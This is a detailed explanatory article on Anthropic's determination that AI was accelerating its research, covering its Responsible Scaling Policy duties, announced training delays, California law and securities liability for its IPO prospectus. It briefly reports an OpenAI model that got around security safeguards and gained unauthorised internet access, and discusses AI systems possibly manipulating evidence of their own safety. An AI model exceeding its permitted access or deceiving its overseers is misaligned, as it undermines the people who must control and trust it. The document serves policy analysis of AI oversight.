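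A different kind of rule would depend on how good a company's safeguards are. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, an undated article from the research organisation Forethought about policies like the RSP, suggests one such rule. A company would work out how fast it could safely advance with its current processes and commit not to go faster. It could exceed the limit if keeping to it would mean falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

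Suppose a company needs three months to test and secure each generation of models. It is within Forethought's limit if a new generation arrives every four months and over the limit if one arrives every two months, regardless of the baseline pace or whether AI caused the change. Anthropic's definition depends on both the baseline and the cause, but not on how long testing and securing the models takes.

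#### A determination is a decision

Anthropic's determination was a judgment based on its own estimates, not a measurement. Two companies with the same data could reach different decisions.

The RSP assigns "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a Risk Report's assessment is adequate. The RSP does not specify who decides whether Anthropic has met the threshold, and the definition does not require an outsider to confirm it.

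Mowshowitz describes decisions under the RSP as "ultimately" a matter of "vibes". In his account, Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up and then decides whether they are high enough. He adds that most of these decisions are good. When discussing the biological tests, he asked what result would have triggered the threshold. The same question applies to AI research, since Anthropic has not published the estimate of acceleration that led to its decision.

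The pace of AI research probably changed little in the eight days between the first two amendments, but Anthropic's judgment did change. New internal data or forecasts may be the reason. METR also published its assessment during those eight days, but it is not known whether that influenced Anthropic.

On November 2, Anthropic forecast only that it might soon meet the threshold, and it first reported meeting it on November 10. Some press reports claimed that its AI had already passed a "red line" on November 2. Rijo described the forecast more accurately for general readers, writing that AI might soon speed up Anthropic's research enough to trigger extra safety rules.

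"Red line" is also a misleading name for the threshold, because it suggests a limit that a company must not cross. Anthropic describes its thresholds as levels that "would call for heightened mitigations", meaning stronger protective measures. Given METR's view in July, the conditions for a doubling may already have been present on November 2, but reporters could not have learned this from the amendment.

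### Why the evidence arrives late

Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. Model scores are a good example, because a company can't measure a model until it has built it. An invented case shows how long the delay can be. A company's research doubles its pace in January, and the staff do not notice:

| Month | Event | What the company can conclude |
|---|---|---|
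| January | Research becomes twice as fast | Nothing, because there is no new model to test |
| April | The first model to benefit appears | It is better than expected, perhaps by luck |
| June | A second model appears | Progress may be faster, but two results could be a coincidence |
| August | A third model appears | There is a new, steeper trend |

The company needs three data points to see the trend, so it recognises the speed-up seven months after it began. By then, it has made as much progress as it used to make in 14 months. If it takes another three months to strengthen its safeguards, they will be ready in November, after progress that would have taken 20 months at the old pace.

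People outside the company have to wait longer. If the company releases each model two months after its own staff start using it, the public will not see the third model until October, nine months after the speed-up began. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford similarly noted that Anthropic's acceleration is visible only in data that include its unreleased models.

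Published estimates for Anthropic have also risen as more results have come in. Besides the rise from about 1.7 to 1.9 mentioned earlier, Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The estimates may have risen because new models gradually revealed an acceleration that was already under way, because the acceleration itself grew, or because the analysts used different methods.

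A company can shorten the delay with leading indicators, which change before the finished model appears. One might be the number of successful experiments a research team completes each month. If that number doubled in January, the company could know by February. But it would have to assume that more successful experiments lead to proportionally better models, which may not be true. The scores of finished models are a more direct measure of what the threshold is about.

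In August, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", as Zinner quotes it. The company therefore had some early evidence as well as lagging indicators, but even the early evidence put the acceleration close enough to two to leave doubt about whether the threshold had been met.

### Deciding on a forecast

This delay is the argument for allowing Anthropic to act on an expectation. Zinner points out that by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it has already happened, so a company that waits for the trend may make its safety decisions too late. The delay is also more harmful if the acceleration feeds on itself, which the pace route is meant to identify. Forethought recommends that AI companies comprehensively forecast the pace of software progress as well as measure it.

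If Anthropic acts on a forecast and the doubling never comes, it will have strengthened its safeguards earlier than necessary. That is probably less harmful than working for months at double speed with safeguards designed for the old pace. But if Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold and nothing unusual followed, people might take the next announcement less seriously.

The larger difficulty is that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what it has forecast, because the company did not say which models it meant, how large a change it expected, or when. Outsiders would need all three to check a forecast. For example, a company might write that it expects the two models it will finish by next June to score at least 170 on a named index, when the baseline trend would give 155. In June, readers could compare the results with the forecast. Anthropic's statement cannot be checked this way,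 because if its next model disappoints, the company may have meant a later one.

The RSP sets neither a time limit nor a required level of confidence for an expected doubling. Anthropic does not seem to count every expectation of a doubling, though. In June, Favaro and Clark already expected acceleration at the company to compound, but in August Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold. It was probably applying some limit on how soon or how likely a doubling had to be, but it has not published one.

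It is also unclear how much the determination depends on the forecast, because Anthropic also cited its overall rate of progress. Cotra thought METR's evidence was enough to conclude that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. If she is right, a forecast only confirms a conclusion that the existing data already support.

The forecast matters much more on a stricter reading of the baseline, because Anthropic would then be relying on future models for the rest of the acceleration needed. If METR's rough estimates are right, progress was only about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. For a doubling on that baseline, the pace would have to rise by another fifth if AI caused all the further acceleration, or by about a third if AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%.

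Anthropic withheld METR's evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable for training methods and detailed results for unreleased models. It applies less to a date and an expected size for the acceleration, from which competitors would learn something about Anthropic's position but little about how to match it.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made his own forecast by extrapolating Anthropic's published data on automation. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd estimated that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that the research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year. His forecast is about Claude's role in the research, not how fast models improve, so it cannot replace the forecast behind the determination.

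Mowshowitz suggests Congress ask for METR's full report and everything else Anthropic knows about the acceleration. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed a subpoena. Lawmakers could then compare the forecasts with the models that follow, and Anthropic would not have to reveal its methods to competitors.

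## What must Anthropic do now that the threshold is met?

Meeting the AI research threshold does not require Anthropic to stop or slow its work. In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic lists several protective measures beside the threshold, but most are goals it was already pursuing. The clearest duty the threshold adds is an outside review of certain Risk Reports, required only if Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed it. Earlier versions were stricter. Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

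Anthropic has since taken steps that the policy does not require. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training the next model and a short waiting period before new models may help build their successors.

### The company's own plan

For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its plan as a company and, separately, its recommendations for the whole industry. The plan for automated research has these parts:

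| Measure | How firm is it? | Does the threshold trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records | Goal | No |
| Carry out ambitious security research | Goal | No |
| Assess alignment systematically | Goal, though every Risk Report must include some alignment evaluations | No |
| Test safeguards better than outside testers do | Goal, completed in October 2026 | No |
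| Publish Risk Reports every three to six months | Firm | No |
| Have outsiders review Risk Reports | Firm under certain conditions | Yes, if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed it |

Anthropic states in a footnote that the plan only summarises other parts of the policy and related documents, and does not indicate "any separate or additional plans". So although Anthropic introduces the plan with the words "We will", a reader has to check each measure's original source to learn how firm it is. The security, monitoring and testing measures come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

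Anthropic calls the first measure "eyes on everything". The company would collect logs of all critical development activity in one place and have AI search them for security threats, for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, and for training that conflicts with its published constitution for Claude. This measure most directly addresses the prospectus's warning about losing visibility over research processes. Its weakness is that AI would do much of the checking. Some monitoring existed before the determination. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic described automated monitoring of internal use, reviews of proposed code changes and restricted environments for AI agents.

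The security research consists of "moonshot" projects, which explore unconventional defences against the world's best-resourced attackers, who might try to steal a model's weights.

In the alignment assessments, Anthropic would examine how Claude tends to behave, partly by studying the model's internal workings. It would also test its own auditing methods by trying to defeat them.

### Risk Reports and outside review

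Anthropic must publish Risk Reports whether or not it has met the threshold. The August report came out on the 14th, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. In it, Anthropic must discuss whether it believes it has crossed the threshold and, "as relevant", whether it is meeting the corresponding standards for reducing risk. The report could be the first full public account of the November determination.

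Anthropic could have to publish an account sooner. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The future models behind the threshold determination might eventually qualify, but only once Anthropic is using one and judges its risks to be significantly greater.

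The threshold matters more for outside review. Anthropic must arrange a full review by at least one external organisation when a Risk Report meets both of these conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the AI research threshold.
- The public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

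Read literally, the policy does not yet require a review, because the November determination did not label any existing model "highly capable". Anthropic could reasonably decide that the determination is enough to require one, but the policy leaves that decision to the company.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review at any time. It must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. The reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

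This kind of review would let outsiders see more evidence, but readers would still depend on the reviewers' judgment. The reviewers could say whether the redactions were reasonable and whether the missing material affected their disagreements with Anthropic, but they could not publish confidential details. They also could not block a model, because that decision stays with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

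Anthropic might conclude that AI poses a high risk across the industry but argue that its own models add relatively little to it. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. This rule applies whether or not the threshold is met, and it could become important if the risk from automated research rises above the "low" rating it received in August.

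Under version 3.4 of the RSP, the main effects of meeting the threshold are the possible outside review and some conditional promises about competitors. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, an AI-written article on the Swedish news site Techkoll (2026), cites the Financial Times as reporting that Anthropic had "activated" part of the RSP. That word could give the impression that new protections had automatically come into force.

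### What Anthropic recommends for the whole industry

The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding than the company's plan. Anthropic thinks that any developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong argument for each of these claims:

- No outsider, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its model weights.
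- Malicious insiders with the highest level of access cannot use the models to do much more catastrophic harm than they otherwise could.
- The models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are unlikely for other reasons to cause a catastrophe on their own.

Anthropic expects the first claim to require security roughly at SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The second would probably require controls that even the developer's chief executive could not get around.

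The third claim is especially hard to establish once AI does much of the research, because the AI systems might be producing the evidence of their own safety and might be good at deception. Anthropic therefore recommends very high standards of evidence, including careful analysis of whether AI systems could have manipulated the key results. Its plan to search development records with AI would need to meet the same standards.

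Anthropic uses these standards to guide its planning and its proposals to governments, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough, but at present it mostly judges its own arguments.

### When competitors affect Anthropic's duties

In an appendix, Anthropic makes commitments that depend on what other developers are doing:

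| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protections | Yes, as needed |
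| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first two rows list the only explicit duties to delay in version 3.4, and meeting the threshold helps trigger both. The first duty also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so a determination about future models could be enough if Anthropic expects to develop one of them soon.

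The condition about competitors is the harder one to meet. It would be difficult for Anthropic to show clearly that nobody else will soon have such a model. OpenAI, for example, was training models powerful enough to worry its own leaders. In September it delayed that training after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

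The duty in the second row applies only if there is strong evidence about all the relevant competitors, so a single careless or secretive developer with a highly capable model would release Anthropic from it. Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with a less careful rival, where commercial pressure to cut corners is probably greatest. Anthropic designed the promises this way because it thinks pausing alone in such a race might not make the world safer.

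Anthropic can still delay voluntarily. Since April 2026, the policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

### Progress on the safety roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap contains goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic can change these goals, but says it will try not to make them easier just because it cannot meet them. It publishes the roadmap with some redactions and gives the full version to all full-time employees.

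Anthropic had completed at least two of the relevant goals before the November determination. By April 2, 2026, it had chosen two moonshot security projects and begun work on them. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the work. Starting the projects was progress, but it did not in itself make the company's models harder to steal.

The other goal concerned jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic runs a "bug bounty" that pays outsiders to find them, and it wanted an internal method that worked at least as well as all the participants combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. It had built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran from April 20 to September 11.

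The comparison used Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons, which block dangerous requests and answers. It is good evidence that Anthropic can find weaknesses in that area, but much weaker evidence for automated research, where the main worry is what models might do inside the company.

One newer goal relates more closely to the determination. In its October 19 roadmap, Anthropic planned to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company said policies to stop dangerous deployments might need to be combined with measures on the speed of research. Anthropic set this goal three weeks before it determined that it had met the threshold.

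### What earlier versions required

In 2024 and 2025, the RSP linked each capability threshold to safeguards that Anthropic had to have in place. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more dangerous capabilities.

Once a model reached AI R&D-4, the level for automating an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case." This document had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had mitigated them. The level also required ASL-3 security, although Anthropic was more worried about models sabotaging its work from inside than about theft. AI R&D-5, the level for dramatically accelerating AI development, required stronger security.

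A more general promise made these requirements binding. When Anthropic published version 2.0 of the policy in October 2024, it said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. If a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would have to wait until they were, even if competitors kept going.

The November determination might not have triggered the old policy's strictest requirements, because that policy had a different test for dramatic acceleration. But if Anthropic had met that test, it would have needed the stronger security before it could continue, a condition the current policy doesn't have.

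Anthropic could also rewrite the requirements behind the old commitment, so the commitment was not permanent. In May 2025, for example, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It had earlier admitted small lapses in its first year under the policy, such as finishing one set of evaluations three days late.

#### Why Anthropic removed the commitment to pause

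Anthropic removed the commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. It explained that the risk to society depends on what all AI developers do. It said that if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

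Anthropic also considered its lists of required controls too rigid for future AI, and now asks for arguments that a system is safe.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that this left the company with "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make a good argument, he wrote, but "They decide what is a good argument." He sympathised with the difficulty of naming every red line in advance but thought it a bad sign if a company could not name any. He also thought the new commitments did not reflect the risks of powerful AI, "especially in the realm of automated R&D". He saw more value in the regular Risk Reports, the roadmap and the requirement that senior leaders approve major advances.

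The objection about arguments applies strongly to the AI research threshold, because Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the threshold, whether a model is highly capable and whether its safety argument is adequate. Outside reviewers can criticise those decisions, which is better than purely internal judgment, but they cannot overrule them.

Anthropic's reasoning is strongest against a long pause by one company in a close race, and weaker against a short delay to finish a specific safeguard, which might reduce the company's lead only slightly. A policy could require short delays and still let the company resume if a less careful competitor was about to overtake it. Anthropic has no such general rule, although its promise for when it is in the lead comes close.

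### The proposed human review and the statement on autonomous development

Anthropic said in the amended prospectus that it was considering changes to the RSP, including mandatory human review of certain research decisions. It also said there that it did not expect to be able to let Claude build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

Neither statement binds the company, and the first describes a change it might make. If Anthropic made that change, it would have to settle which decisions need review, who would review them and whether a reviewer could stop the work. A rule that a person must approve every major training run would be easy to check. If AI had designed a run, it would be more valuable to require that people understand the reasons for it, but that would be much harder to verify.

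The second is only a prediction, and Anthropic could revise it if its methods improved. AI could also do nearly all the work on a new model without reaching the limit, as long as people still supervised and understood the process.

Version 3.4 contains no rule on either subject. For "large-scale, fully autonomous research", it requires only that Risk Reports cover the internal models used, so the research itself is allowed. Making either statement a rule would require the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose the change and the board to approve it after consulting the trust. Anthropic would then have to publish the new version by the day it took effect. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2.

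### What Anthropic announced on November 30

Amodei went further than the prospectus in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay published 20 days after the determination. He argued that companies need to "slow down enough" to get through the present stage of AI development safely. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

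Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the term "full RSI" for recursive self-improvement without any human intervention or understanding. He thought AI might be capable of this in the near future and that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do it" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). This rejects full RSI more clearly than the prediction in the prospectus does, but it is still his view and not a rule in the RSP.

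Anthropic took several practical steps:

- It delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety and security work has not progressed enough by January, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).
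- It paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- It planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work and to replace some third-party software with its own code, which should make its model weights harder to steal. Deutscher (2026) described both plans in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*.
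- It adopted a 14-day waiting period for new models that advance the frontier of capabilities.

Lotz reports that Amodei called the training delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold did not require any of these steps. Amodei presented them as first steps towards the legislation he was proposing, and hoped to formalise them over time. Until Anthropic formalises them, it can change or end them without amending the RSP.

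#### How much the waiting period would slow research

For 14 days after training a frontier model, Anthropic will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable. The rule delays the feedback loop behind the AI research threshold, in which a better model speeds up work on the next one. It also gives staff time to test the model before using it for this research.

Researchers can keep working with older models during the wait, so they lose less than 14 days of progress. If a new model would double their speed, the work they do in those 14 days would have taken seven days with it, so they lose seven days. If it would make them only 25% faster, they lose about three. The rule therefore delays research most when models are improving fastest.

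Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about advanced AI, estimated the effect over many generations of models. Keeping the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, mainly because other research would continue. Lifland thought this last figure was slightly too low. These are all middle estimates from a model with wide uncertainty.

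Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted. Lifland estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Reuters saw the gap between the recommended wait and Anthropic's as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

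In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the 14-day wait so inadequate that he was almost speechless. He compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in thick fog, where the driver needs to stop, not just slow down a little. He considered a case in which six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, so the rule would delay the whole process by less than three months, even if every day of waiting delayed it by a day.

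Lifland was more positive, calling the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and seeing value in practising the technique. But he also wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If the estimates are roughly right, the waiting period is useful mainly as a trial of a rule that Anthropic or a government could later make stricter.

### Can California enforce the policy?

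Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. A safety framework that a developer writes for itself is therefore partly enforceable in California.

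However, the RSP is not necessarily that framework. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". Breaking a promise in the RSP would violate this part of the law only if Anthropic's compliance framework contained the same promise. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and that ban could cover some claims Anthropic makes elsewhere.

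SB 53 would add little to the AI research threshold even if it covered the whole RSP. A court could require Anthropic to publish a Risk Report on time, but it could not easily punish the company for missing a goal that the policy describes as uncertain. The law also does not require developers to slow down when AI research accelerates. They can change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change and their reasons within 30 days.

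Under Amodei's proposals, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and independent evaluators would have access similar to employees'. The government could block training or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. According to Lotz, Amodei wants any federal law to set mainly a minimum standard, so that states could impose stricter rules in most areas.

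## Why does a prospectus say this, and how far can its wording be relied on?

US securities law requires a company to disclose the main risks of buying its shares, and investors can sue if the company misleads them. This gives weight to Anthropic's admission that it had missed an acceleration, as does the fact that a company has little reason to invent such a failure. A warning about what might happen is weaker evidence, because companies protect themselves by listing as many dangers as they can. Anthropic was also selling shares in a business that depends on AI speeding up its research, so its commercial motives also affect how far the wording can be relied on.

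### What the SEC requires

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's general disclosure rules for companies, covers risk factors. Under the text reprinted by the National Law Review, a company must discuss the "material factors" that make an investment in it speculative or risky. Before 2020, companies had to discuss the "most significant" factors. The SEC changed the wording to focus companies on the risks that reasonable investors would consider important. It expected fewer generic warnings and possibly shorter sections.

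Courts treat a fact as material if a reasonable investor would probably have thought it significantly changed the overall information available. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this test to a technology company's risk factors in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021). Anthropic sells AI models, so it would struggle to argue that a doubling in the pace of AI progress was immaterial.

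The company must write in plain English and put the risk factors near the front of the prospectus, directly after the summary if there is one, according to FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors*. Anthropic's risk factors fill 90 pages, according to the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). In *Anthropic's IPO statement*, the blogger Carpenter (2026) counted 135 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the whole 409-page document.

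Item 105 does not require a company to estimate how likely each risk is. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's list included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", the Pentagon and the reputation of its chief executive. Readers cannot tell from the list alone which of these Anthropic considers most likely.

### Liability for false or misleading statements

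Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 allows buyers to sue over an untrue statement of a material fact in a registration statement. They can also sue if the company left out a material fact that it was required to include, or whose omission made the document misleading. The possible defendants include the company, its directors, everyone who signed the document and the banks that underwrote the sale.

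Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed the document was accurate. The company cannot use that defence, so Anthropic could be liable for an honest mistake about a material fact even if its directors were not.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83. Suppose someone bought one on the market for $95, sold it for $60 and sued successfully. The law caps the purchase price used to calculate damages at the offering price, so the buyer could recover at most $23 (83 − 60) of the $35 loss. If Anthropic proved that $15 of that $23 had other causes, such as a general fall in technology shares, it would owe $8. With 980 million shares sold, each dollar of damages per share could cost up to $980 million.

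Buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered the problem or should have discovered it, and no later than three years after the offering. For Anthropic's IPO, the final deadline falls in November 2029.

Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood when it became effective, just before the sale. Anthropic could therefore correct a misleading sentence from October without facing a Section 11 claim over the old version, and it had a strong reason to recheck every risk factor before trading began. The final wording matters most legally, and it may differ from that of November 10.

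#### No safe harbour for a first share sale

A legal safe harbour generally protects companies that are already public from liability for a forecast if they label it as forward-looking and add meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without such warnings, an investor has to prove that an executive knew the forecast was false or misleading.

Anthropic could not use this protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company qualifies only if it already has to file regular reports with the SEC when it makes the statement. The law also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering.

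Rose writes in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor* that companies going public do not share projections publicly because "the liability risk is too great". This may help explain why Anthropic cited its expectations for future models without giving any figures or dates. Anthropic has not given this as its reason, and it could also have been protecting commercial secrets. But investors could have sued over a forecast precise enough for outsiders to check.

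Anthropic could still rely on an older, judge-made defence called "bespeaks caution", under which a forecast is less likely to mislead investors if suitable warnings accompany it. The law firm Venable's guide *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) calls this an important line of defence where the statutory safe harbour is unavailable, though the exact standards vary between courts. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, advises that well-written risk factors help a company defend itself later. A company that warns of a danger is therefore protecting itself as well as informing its investors.

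### Warning about something that has already happened

A warning protects a company much less if the company already knows that the danger has become real. The Ninth Circuit has applied this principle in two prominent cases against technology companies.

In 2018, Google discovered that a software fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed private data from hundreds of thousands of users over three years. Google's lawyers and policy staff described this and other weaknesses in an internal memo. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors warned that privacy concerns could damage its reputation and results, but neither report mentioned the fault.

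A lower court dismissed the investors' lawsuit. In June 2021, the Ninth Circuit revived the part about these reports, holding that a warning that something "could" or "may" happen can mislead a reasonable investor if the company knows it has already happened.

Alphabet argued that there was nothing left to disclose because Google had fixed the fault. The judges disagreed, partly because Google could not determine how far the damage had spread, which pointed to wider problems with its security controls. The same reasoning could apply to a company that was late to notice AI speeding up its research. Even after the company had measured the acceleration, the delay would suggest a weakness in its monitoring.

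The judges contrasted Alphabet's reports with an earlier case in which investors claimed that Tesla's warnings about future challenges hid existing ones. The investors lost on that point because Tesla had acknowledged in the same disclosure that it had already experienced such challenges.

**Facebook.** In the Ninth Circuit's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023), shareholders challenged Facebook's warning that misuse of users' data could harm its business, because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. According to The D&O Diary (2023), a blog about lawsuits against company directors, the lower court rejected the claim because the misconduct was already public when Facebook issued the warning. The appeals judges said this approach "overlooks the reality of what Facebook knew".

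Facebook's case matters for Anthropic because METR published evidence of the acceleration on November 5, two weeks before trading began. Anthropic could not safely assume that this made disclosure in the prospectus unnecessary. Under Section 11, a company can defeat a buyer's claim by proving that they already knew about the omission, but a report on another organisation's website does not prove that every buyer had read it.

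In both cases, the judges decided only that the investors' written allegations were strong enough for the case to continue, not that the company had deceived anyone. Another appeals court took a different view in an unpublished decision, finding that warnings about future harm would not generally mislead investors about the present. The Alphabet judges declined to follow that decision.

Alphabet petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether risk factors had to disclose that a risk had "come to fruition in the past". The Court declined to take that case but agreed to hear Facebook's appeal. Government lawyers, including several from the SEC, supported the shareholders in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*. In November 2024 the Court dismissed Facebook's appeal without answering the question, so the Ninth Circuit's decision stands.

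Both cases concerned Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, a general law against securities fraud. It differs from Section 11 in ways that matter for an IPO:

| | Section 10(b) | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Deception connected with buying or selling any security | Registration statements |
| Must the investor prove intent or deliberate recklessness? | Yes | No |
| Must the investor have relied on the statement? | Yes | Usually not |

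A buyer of Anthropic's shares could therefore use the reasoning from the Alphabet and Facebook cases without having to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive anyone.

### What this suggests about Anthropic's edits

On October 26, Anthropic wrote that it "may not identify" an acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that it had "in the past not identified" one. The Alphabet decision encourages this kind of correction. If Anthropic already knew in October that it had missed an acceleration, it was presenting a past event as only a possibility. The November wording is closer to Tesla's disclosure, in which the company admitted that the problem had already occurred.

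The connection is an inference. Anthropic has not explained the edit, and it could have had other reasons, such as new internal analysis or its work with METR, whose review ended on October 29. But law firms do advise clients to look for this problem. Morrison Foerster's *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures*, written a week after the Alphabet decision, suggested adding a general disclaimer that describing a risk does not imply it has not already happened. Anthropic's admission is more useful to readers than such a disclaimer, which a company could add to every risk factor without revealing anything.

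The Tesla case may also help explain why Anthropic admitted so little. Tesla's acknowledgement was enough even though it concerned the general kind of challenge it faced. Anthropic's lawyers may have thought a brief admission without a date or size would be enough too.

The same reasoning applies to the November 10 edit. The prospectus had said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the AI research threshold. Once Anthropic determined that it met the threshold, it had to update that sentence before the registration statement became effective. This probably explains why the determination appeared in the prospectus before Anthropic had written a fuller account for the public.

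#### Did SEC staff ask for the changes?

SEC staff may have asked Anthropic for either edit, but no comment letters on the filing were public as of December 5, 2026. Under the SEC waiting period described earlier, any letters could appear from about December 17.

If the regulator's staff asked in a letter whether Anthropic had ever failed to notice an acceleration, the admission was at least partly a response to them. If they never raised the subject, Anthropic or its advisers probably decided to add the admission themselves. Anthropic's replies could be more informative than the questions, because a company sometimes has to justify a sentence's wording by explaining the facts behind it.

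### How much a warning or an admission is worth

The threat of lawsuits gives a company good reason to disclose known problems, but also to warn of problems that may never occur. An extra warning adds little length to a section of about 90 pages and could help the company if it is sued.

An invented example shows how much this affects a reader's conclusions. Suppose that a reader begins by thinking that a claim has a 50% chance of being true. The claim might be that a future danger is serious, or that a company missed something in the past. The reader then finds either a general warning or an admission in the prospectus:

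| | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance of finding it if the claim is false | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Admission of a past failure | 50% | 2% | 96% |

The warning barely changes the reader's estimate, because the company would almost certainly have included it whether or not it was true, but the admission changes it a lot, because few companies would report a failure that had not happened. The exact percentages matter much less than how much likelier the company is to write the sentence when it is true.

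Anthropic's statement that capabilities could outpace safeguards is a warning of the first kind. Readers can conclude that Anthropic considers the danger important enough to mention, but not that it is likely. The sentence about having missed an acceleration is good evidence that this happened at least once, but readers can't tell from it how serious the failure was.

Readers can be confident that Anthropic decided it had met the threshold, because reporting a decision it had not made would be reckless. They will find it harder to judge whether the pace of progress had really doubled, because the prospectus gives only the general basis for the decision.

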